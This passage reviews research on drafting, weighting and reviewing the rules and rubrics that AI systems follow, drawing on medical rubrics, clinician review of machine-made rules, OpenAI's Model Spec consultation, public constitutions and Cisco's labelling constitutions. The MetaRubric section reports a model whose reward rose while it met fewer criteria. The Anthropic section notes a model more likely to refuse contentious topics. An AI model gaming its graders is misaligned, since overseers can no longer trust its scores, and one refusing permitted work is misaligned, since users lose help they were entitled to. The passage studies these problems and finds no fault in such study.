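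### Criteria written by people and by models

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who writes the criteria. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. The versions in the table differed only in the source of the training reward.

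| Source of the training reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10, without criteria | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model generated without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model generated from reference answers | 35.9% |

Generated criteria did about as well as human ones, but only if the model had a good answer to work from. The human criteria may have had an advantage because they came from the same benchmark as the test.

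The reference answers raised the score by 3.9 percentage points, presumably because they contained medical knowledge that the model would otherwise have left out of its criteria. If this carries over to robots, an expert could improve the rules by describing what the robot should do in a few specific falls before the model drafts them. This might take less effort than correcting forty rules afterwards. However, Gunjal and colleagues didn't have anyone edit the generated criteria, so their results don't show what a reviewer would have added.

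They also tested importance labels, which marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the other criteria were worth including. Keeping all the criteria but removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. That difference is small, but it gives no sign that the labels helped.

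When the researchers turned the labels into numbers, they chose the values themselves: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Adding up the weighted criteria did worse overall than letting the grader read the labelled criteria and give a single score. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

Weights mattered much less here than they did for Gaebler and colleagues, probably because the criteria for a good medical answer mostly agree with each other. An answer that gives the right dose and explains it well scores highly with almost any weights, as Dawes would have predicted. Gaebler and colleagues made large changes to weights on questions where the criteria conflicted. Reviewers of a care robot's rules should therefore spend their time on the weights of rules that often conflict, such as fast help and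 privacy.

### Criteria that a model revises during training

A language model can also revise the criteria without a reviewer. Fan and Yoon (2026) developed a method for this in *MetaRubric* after noticing that graders often gave credit for things an answer didn't contain. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

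Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and deleted everything that could have earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they trained a model with these graders, its reward rose, but stronger models judged that it was meeting fewer of the criteria. Judged by reward alone, the system would have seemed to be following its rules better.

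The method gives each answer three scores on every criterion: whether it meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between rounds of training, the method also changes the criteria's weights and wording.

The weights shift towards whatever the model keeps getting wrong. If $L_g$ is the failure rate for a group of similar criteria and $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate, the method updates the logarithm of the group's weight adjustment, $\tau_g$, by

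$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta \, (L_g - \bar{L})$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. Limits on the changes stop a desirable extra from outweighing an essential requirement. A weight here partly reflects how much practice the model needs, so a reviewer shouldn't read it as a pure measure of importance.

The method is allowed to clarify a criterion's wording but not to change what it requires. It accepts a revision only if the grader then agrees more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and a separate check finds that the meaning is the same. It revised 45.2% of the 10,448 physician-written criteria used for HealthBench.

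The table gives accuracy scores on the hardest HealthBench questions. The fourth column shows the best result from three other training algorithms, which don't revise the criteria.

| Model | Before training | Standard training, fixed criteria | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

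MetaRubric scored two to three points higher than standard training with fixed criteria, but less than one point higher than the best alternative, and slightly lower for one model. Revising the criteria did help, since Qwen3-4B's score fell by 3.17 points when Fan and Yoon froze the wording and weights but kept the rest of the method.

Fan and Yoon then trained a new Qwen3-4B model with the final, revised criteria from the start. It scored 9.04, below the 10.56 from standard training with fixed criteria. They suggest that the revisions helped because each one addressed the mistakes the model was making at the time. They ran each version only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Even so, criteria that look clearer on paper may not produce better behaviour when they are used from the start of training.

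Fan and Yoon's results show that useful revision doesn't require people once good criteria exist. However, the method relied on physicians for the original requirements and included no way to check whether those requirements were right. Fan and Yoon also didn't compare the model's revisions with revisions by physicians.

### Clinicians who judged machine-made rules

In an older experiment, experts did judge a machine's rules, and researchers measured the effect of removing the rules the experts disagreed with. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, used 24,508 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to derive 126 rules for predicting whether a patient would die in the hospital. Each rule described a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness.

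Fifteen clinicians used a five-point scale to estimate whether each group's risk of death was higher or lower than average. They didn't see the actual death rates, so the machine's answer couldn't influence them. The estimates took an average of 41 minutes. Gennatas and colleagues then ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' estimates and by the death rates, and looked at the rules whose two ranks differed most.

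One of these rules concerned patients with very low scores on a consciousness scale, who had died less often than the clinicians expected. The database turned out to give the lowest possible score to every patient on a breathing tube, because nobody could test how responsive they were. Of these patients, 19% died, compared with 28% of patients with low scores but no tube.

The clinicians also expected patients with high blood oxygen to do well, but the data showed that these patients had a higher risk. The breathing tube was a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the data that distorts the relationship between two others. Among patients with high oxygen readings, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. Oxygen readings were missing for 54% of patients, most of whom had no tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. The model had therefore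 learned to use the oxygen figure as a sign of whether a patient had a tube, while the clinicians were thinking about what oxygen does for the body.

The clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise fairly stable, and underestimated the danger of some abnormal blood results. Disagreement between an expert and a rule is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't show which is wrong.

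Gennatas and colleagues next removed the rules with the most disagreement and rebuilt the model. Its predictions got worse on other patients from the same database but improved on two newer datasets, one with the same patients after the database's managers had recoded some measurements and one with new patients from the following four years. The model needed about 400 training cases to reach its best accuracy with the rules that clinicians largely agreed with, and about 800 with all the rules. Accuracy fell, however, when the researchers removed all but the 53 rules with the closest agreement.

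*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with 25 clinicians and 46 rules for predicting when a child can safely come off a ventilator. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a success above a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the hospital unit that supplied the training data, using the clinicians' judgements changed accuracy from 0.817 to 0.814, not a significant difference. In a different unit, accuracy rose from 0.791 to 0.799, a small but statistically reliable gain that may be slightly inflated because it comes from the best of several versions.

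The clinicians and the model disagreed most about lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. None in the training data had come off it successfully, so the model ranked their chances lowest of all 46 groups. The clinicians ranked their chances among the best. In the test data, about 20% of such children in the same unit and 40% in the other unit came off it successfully, so the clinicians had been right to doubt the rule.

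Researchers still use this approach. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes an intensive care warning system in which clinical experts help select from 389 machine-generated rules before final training.

### Why normative rules lack an outside check

These studies come closest to showing that expert review of machine-made rules improves a system by an independent standard. The rules predict outcomes such as death in hospital, so researchers can check the clinicians' and the model's judgments against what happened to the patients.

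Normative rules have no outcome to test them against. If a robot keeps the curtains closed because the user is undressed, no later event will show that privacy should have outweighed the user's request. The user may be annoyed or grateful, but somebody still has to decide how much that reaction should count. More data may therefore not settle an expert's disagreement with a normative rule.

Normative rules often depend on predictions. An organisation reviewing the rule against calling for help after a minor fall could check past records to see how many falls that looked minor turned out to be serious. It would still have to decide how many unnecessary calls are acceptable to avoid missing one serious injury. Separating the prediction from this value judgement would let reviewers test the prediction and argue only about the judgement.

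If reviewers say what the robot should do before they read the draft, as the clinicians did with risk, a large disagreement between their answers and the draft might reveal a fault in the data or sensors as well as a bad rule. No study in this group tested this on normative rules.

### Testing each edit on past cases

Without an outside check, a reviewer can at least test whether an edit keeps the decisions that people have already approved. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that does this for household choices, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich. A language model asks the user a few questions and turns the answers into short rules, for example to serve drinks cold. The user then accepts each decision or names a better one. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, the system may ask another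 question and propose a change to its rules.

The system adopts the new rules $R'$ only if they do at least as well as the current rules $R$ on a stored set $S$ of past decisions:

$$\text{accuracy}(R', S) \geq \text{accuracy}(R, S)$$

In an experiment with 30 people, CLIPR made the preferred choice 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of tasks, compared with 69.5% for a system that kept the conversation but didn't turn it into rules. On unfamiliar tasks the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences, but they influenced the rules by answering questions and didn't edit the text.

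Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested the check, using a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers. Across three sets of tasks, the system proposed 33 changes to the rules and accepted 8. Accuracy was higher with the check on all three sets, though Hyk and Saisubramanian describe the gain as small. The check blocked most of the bad changes, but about a quarter got through because they did no damage on the stored cases.

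The check has other weaknesses as a safeguard for ethical rules. It compares average accuracy, so it would accept an edit that corrected two drink orders but caused an error in one emergency call. The algorithm as written also clears its stored cases after each accepted edit, so a later edit could undo an earlier success and still pass. The check also relies on the user having stable preferences and giving feedback on every decision, which a resident who has just fallen may be unable to do.

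The more basic risk is that the rules come to fit only the stored cases. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, saw this happen when four engineers used the RulesLearner tool to select and edit machine-made rules for finding contract sentences about communication between the parties. The training contracts came from IBM and the test contracts from other organisations.

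The two engineers who did best at editing the machine's rules achieved F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.39 on the test contracts, while an engineer of similar experience who wrote rules from scratch scored 0.22. Another engineer's edited rules scored 0.78 on the training contracts but 0.11 on the test contracts. The tool displayed the training score throughout, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she relied on it because she knew little about this type of sentence. They didn't test the machine's rules without edits, so the study can't show how much the editing contributed.

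A test on past cases can also reject good edits. When Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules that clinicians doubted, predictions got worse on patients from the same database and better on newer data. A program that accepted only edits that did at least as well on the old records would have kept the faulty rules. The clinicians' judgements were useful because the clinicians knew something that the records didn't contain, so a test on those records couldn't measure the benefit.

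Past cases therefore work better as a warning that the reviewer can overrule than as a veto. Some of the test cases should come from another care home or describe situations that haven't happened yet. If no resident has ever been unconscious after a fall, the stored cases won't reveal that a rule leaves an unconscious person on the floor.

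## What organisations have done with reviewed rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco, Amazon and a mental health research group have built ways for people to review the rules that a language model follows or enforces. Their accounts are good evidence of who drafted the rules, who could change them and what changed, but contain much less about how the systems behaved afterwards. None involves a robot or a planner.

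### How OpenAI consulted the public

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, where each rule has an authority level. Users can override many of the rules, such as the one against insulting them, but neither users nor developers can override rules at the highest level, called root. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final text.

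OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people outside the company, in 19 countries. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own, but they didn't review the Model Spec itself.

To find where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Spec to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

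The 80% probably overstates how well the text itself matches public opinion. OpenAI had earlier trained the model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this likely affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording, and the system kept the suggestions that brought the model's rankings closer to the public's. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's written comments supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, for example that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher couldn't read comments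 from a million people.

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey couldn't capture. A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), lists three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its subject | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule |
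| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Could enable political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

The old wording already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording, in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), adds that the permission applies to any politician, party or campaign. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also credit the survey with several other improvements in September 2025, without listing them.

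The refused proposal concerned a root rule, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with high authority. An example in the Spec shows why people might have wanted the change. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate but may not tailor them to him. The Spec's reason is that anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

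Someone judging a single conversation will probably find the tailored answer more helpful. The danger appears only when someone requests a million such answers, and OpenAI accepts that the survey covered individual answers, not effects on society. This is a reasonable ground for overruling the survey. But OpenAI also didn't show participants its final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood them or whether the large-scale risk would have changed their minds.

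### Public ratings as importance weights

The same participants also gave the criteria importance weights. They rated each ready-made criterion from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this), and also rated any criterion they wrote themselves. OpenAI published their criteria for 986 prompts, about 15,000 in all, in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026).

Hitzig and colleagues turned the ratings into scores in two ways. The full version keeps every usable criterion. If $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, an answer that meets the criterion gains

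$$\bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}$$

before the total is divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the effect weakens as the number grows. For example, a criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people is worth 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10, because participants didn't see each other's criteria. One person with a strong opinion can therefore count as much as 16 people who care moderately.

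The short version keeps up to four criteria per prompt and weights them equally. Language models and human reviewers merged duplicates and picked highly rated criteria that were meant to be compatible with each other.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions with 982 people on new answers to 140 of the prompts. With either version, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time. Both versions predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting 75% (full) and 76% (short) of pairs in the right order. Once the ratings had helped to choose four good criteria, the exact weights brought no detectable improvement in this test, much as Dawes would have predicted.

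Choosing compatible criteria was hard. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short list requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also a statement that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. An answer can hardly do both. Yet in the published scores, one model got full marks on both criteria for an answer that mostly leaves a blank for the family's own belief. Fan and Yoon found similarly generous grading of medical answers.

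The study's data could also show whether following the public's criteria improves an answer. For each prompt, a language model rewrote a popular answer twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once just to make it clearer and more helpful, and participants ranked both versions. Hitzig and colleagues used the rankings to check their scores but don't report how often people preferred the version rewritten to meet more of the criteria.

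### Whether the models behaved differently

A change to the Model Spec doesn't immediately change a model. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months away, and says its models don't yet follow it fully. Training may lag behind the text, teach behaviour the text forbids, or fail to cover a situation that arises in use.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, measured how well models follow their own developers' rules. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, and less often with some important ones, including the rule on political manipulation. The model used to judge compliance was also from OpenAI, so it may misread the rules in the same ways as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, months before the revised political wording, so its score can't be used to judge the revision.

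OpenAI's own tests show that newer models comply with the Spec more than older ones. The tests can't isolate the effect of the public's suggestions, because each new model also differs from the last in its training data and methods. To measure that effect, OpenAI would need to train or instruct the same model with the old wording and with the new, then have people compare the answers without knowing which wording produced each. People might see no difference for the political clarification, which mostly restated an existing permission.

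Anthropic ran a similar comparison with an earlier model. In its 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers kept statements supported across groups with different opinions, merged overlapping ones and reworded the results as training principles. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on a constitution Anthropic had written.

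The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse.

This is better evidence than a before-and-after record because the researchers trained both models for the comparison. But unlike Gaebler and colleagues' reweighting experiments, it tests a whole constitution, so it can't show which principle reduced the bias. It also can't show whether the public would have improved an existing draft, because the public wrote its own principles instead of editing Anthropic's.

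### Goals from the public, rules from experts

People may agree on what a chatbot should achieve but disagree about how it should behave to achieve it. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the American public for the goals and mental health experts for the rules. The study covered three kinds of conversation about mental health: requests for information, non-urgent problems, and emergencies.

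About 300 members of the public discussed what they wanted, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had support even in the groups least likely to agree. Seven experts refined the drafts in two hours of workshops, and about 300 members of the public voted on the results. An objective passed if it had the support of more than 75% of voters overall and more than 66% in every group the researchers compared, such as age groups and political parties.

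Support for the final objectives was between 96% and 98% overall, and at least 92% in every group. An earlier project used a similar process to write a policy on how a chatbot should behave, and that policy had 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that objectives are easier to agree on because people don't have to predict a rule's effects. Another likely reason is that objectives are vaguer, so people who support the same one may have different things in mind.

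GPT-4 drafted some of the rules from answers that experts had judged good or bad, along with their explanations, and the experts wrote the others. The experts then helped cut the list to between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation.

The importance weights came from the experts' predictions. For every rule and objective, several experts said whether the rule would help, hurt or make no difference. If $i_{rj}$ is the share of experts who thought rule $r$ would help objective $j$, and $d_{rj}$ is the share who thought it would hurt, the rule's weight is the average difference over all $J$ objectives:

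$$w_r = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} (i_{rj} - d_{rj})$$

For example, if four of five experts think a rule helps an objective and one thinks it does harm, the rule scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on that objective. The final weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

These weights measure how many experts expect a benefit, but not how large they expect it to be. A rule that every expert considers slightly useful gets more weight than a rule that half of them think would save lives and the other half think would make no difference. The formula also counts every objective equally, even though the public had ranked them by preference.

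In a test of the rules, GPT-4o graded how well 65 answers followed each one, and each answer's score was a weighted average of its grades. Mental health experts separately judged how well the same answers served the objectives, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.841 with the scores. An answer that the experts approved of would score higher than one that they didn't about 96% of the time.

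The rules therefore reproduce expert opinion well, at least on 65 answers. But nobody used them to train or restrain a chatbot, or tracked what happened to the people who had asked for help, so the study doesn't show whether the rules would lead to better behaviour in use. Because experts supplied both the rules and the standard for judging them, a rule that most experts wrongly believe in would raise the correlation and still do harm.

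Konya and colleagues didn't score the answers with GPT-4's unedited rules either, so their results don't show what the experts' editing added. They suggest that a model might one day judge answers directly against the objectives, without rules, but they didn't test this, so their results don't show whether the rules were needed.

### A person who directs and a model that drafts

Cisco uses reviewed rules to label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. The labels help it build and test filters for harmful content. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the company replaced short definitions with long documents called constitutions. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines.

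The team started with a public definition, a workbook for human labellers and the instructions inside existing software. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated each contradiction and recorded a ruling.

Since then, a model has done most of the drafting. A person notices a mistake and gives a direction, such as pointing out that a flagged message is only professional criticism. The model rewrites the relevant passages and checks them against the rest of the document and the other constitutions. The person then accepts the change, rejects it or gives a new direction.

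To find the next problem, models from different companies label the same conversations. Where their labels differ, a model traces the difference to an unclear passage and drafts a correction for the person to review. The team then tests the corrected document on the same conversations to check that the difference is gone and no new ones have appeared.

Berlin and Swanda tested the finished constitutions on conversations not used in this process. In one test, three people and three models read the same documents and judged whether a user intended harm. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each trio disagreed on.

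| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In a second test, on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, models given a one-paragraph definition disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full constitutions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and the largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, still disagreed about ten times as often as the strongest models, so applying a long rule set requires a sufficiently capable model.

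Most of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target and insults aimed at the AI itself. This is good evidence that detailed rules make labels more consistent, but weaker evidence that the person's involvement helped, because the comparison was between short and long definitions. A constitution that a model had extended without anyone's approval might have produced equally consistent labels.

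Consistency also doesn't show that the labels are right. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that people often flagged a conversation because it sounded harmful, without applying the constitution's tests. In one case, they flagged a death threat with no identifiable target. They were wrong by the constitution's standard, but their reaction might also have been a reason to reconsider the rule. When clinicians disagreed with machine-made rules about intensive care, some of the rules turned out to be faulty.

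The reviewer also mostly sees and approves one correction at a time, because Berlin and Swanda consider it far too much work to read a whole constitution and check how every rule affects the others. Even if each correction is sensible, the document can slowly become stricter or more lenient than anyone intended. An occasional review of decisions from across the whole category would help to catch this.

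### Rules extracted from a company's documents

Amazon sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, in which the reviewed rules are written in formal logic. It became generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. A customer uploads a document, such as a policy on staff leave, and the software extracts variables and the logical rules that connect them. Each variable has a description in ordinary language. An expert on the policy can correct the rules and descriptions and write test questions with the expected results.

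When a chatbot later answers a question about leave, a language model translates the conversation into those variables, and a solver checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. The solver uses methods related to the conflict checks on SLEEC rules and has the same weakness, because its result depends on the variables having their intended meaning. For example, if the policy gives parental leave to anyone who has worked for the company for a year, the expert has to make sure that the description of "time worked" states whether unpaid leave counts. Otherwise, the solver may approve a wrong answer even though its logic is valid.

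Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99% for these checks. This is the company's own figure for how well the tool verifies answers. It doesn't measure what share of rules the software extracts correctly from customers' documents, or how much the expert's corrections contribute.

Review is easier here in one respect than it is for ethical rules, because the expert can compare each extracted rule with a sentence in the policy. Someone reviewing a care robot's rule about privacy usually has no such text. The tool does not assess whether the leave policy is fair, which remains a question for whoever wrote it.

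### Who should review

OpenAI asked the public but kept the final decision, Cisco relies on its own staff, and Amazon expects its customers to know their policies. Konya and colleagues offer a more principled way to divide the work, in which people state their goals and experts write the rules. In their example, Alice wants a chatbot to help someone survive a health crisis. If she has to choose between two answers, she may pick the more dangerous one because she knows little about medicine. Leaving the rules to experts prevents her lack of medical knowledge from working against her goal.

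This works well as long as the goals don't conflict. Nearly everyone may support both keeping people safe and respecting their wishes, but a chatbot talking to a suicidal person who refuses help has to put one before the other. An expert who writes the rule for that case is making a moral choice as well as a medical prediction. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, and medical training can't either. Under Konya and colleagues' method, the public approves the goals but doesn't vote on the rules that decide between them.

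Asking users directly has its own difficulty, because their answers depend on how they are asked. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another with the general principles that other people wanted AI to follow. The reasons were mostly about directness and helpfulness, while the principles were much more often about tone, fairness and safety. People who react to ordinary answers seldom mention dangers that those answers don't contain, so a rule set built only from their reactions would probably neglect rare but serious harms.

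A choice without a reason is also easy to misread. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a user types a nonsense sentence, and two answers politely ask what it means. A person preferred the longer answer because they found the shorter one snarky for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only this choice might infer a rule in favour of detail.

Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn reasons and general principles into a constitution, and compared it with one that a model had inferred from choices alone. People strongly preferred the first, both for themselves and for governing AI more widely. Models trained on the two constitutions nevertheless scored about the same on standard benchmarks, although the one trained on the preferred constitution put more emphasis on ethics and safety. Because the preferred constitution drew on both reasons and general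 principles, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Somebody has to decide what happens when participants disagree. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for language models that a country builds for its own citizens, with Denmark as their example. They distinguish consultation, in which an organisation listens but has no duty to act, from processes that give people binding power. They don't reject consultation, but they want organisations to be clear about which they are offering. OpenAI's survey was consultation by this definition, because the company could refuse any proposal and did refuse some.

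They also object to a constitution that records only the winning view. They propose labelling each provision "settled", "underdetermined" or "contested". A provision is settled if people agree on it after discussion, and underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the law differs between countries. It is contested if informed people still disagree about values and the disagreement divides social groups. A contested provision contains the main wording and the minority's wording, with a note of who supported each and why. The same body drafts both so that the minority's version isn't worse written.

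Such a record would make rule review easier to audit. For example, an outsider could see if care-home residents' wishes were repeatedly recorded as the minority view and overruled in favour of the managers' wishes. In its published account, OpenAI gives little detail about which groups disagreed, although it recognises that these disagreements matter.

The evidence for Beltoft and colleagues' process is a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned members held three quarters of the seats on the decision-making body. That is a large condition, because choosing those members is a good part of the problem. The simulation also tests only whether the process can withstand sabotage, not whether the resulting rules serve people better than rules written by a few experts.

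For a care robot, it would make sense for nurses to judge the predictions behind a rule and for residents to make the value judgements, such as how much privacy to give up for faster help. Residents may disagree, however. A chatbot could present both views, but a robot outside a bathroom has to go in or wait. The home could let each resident choose between the main rule and the minority's, as Beltoft and colleagues also allow, as long as the choice affects nobody else.
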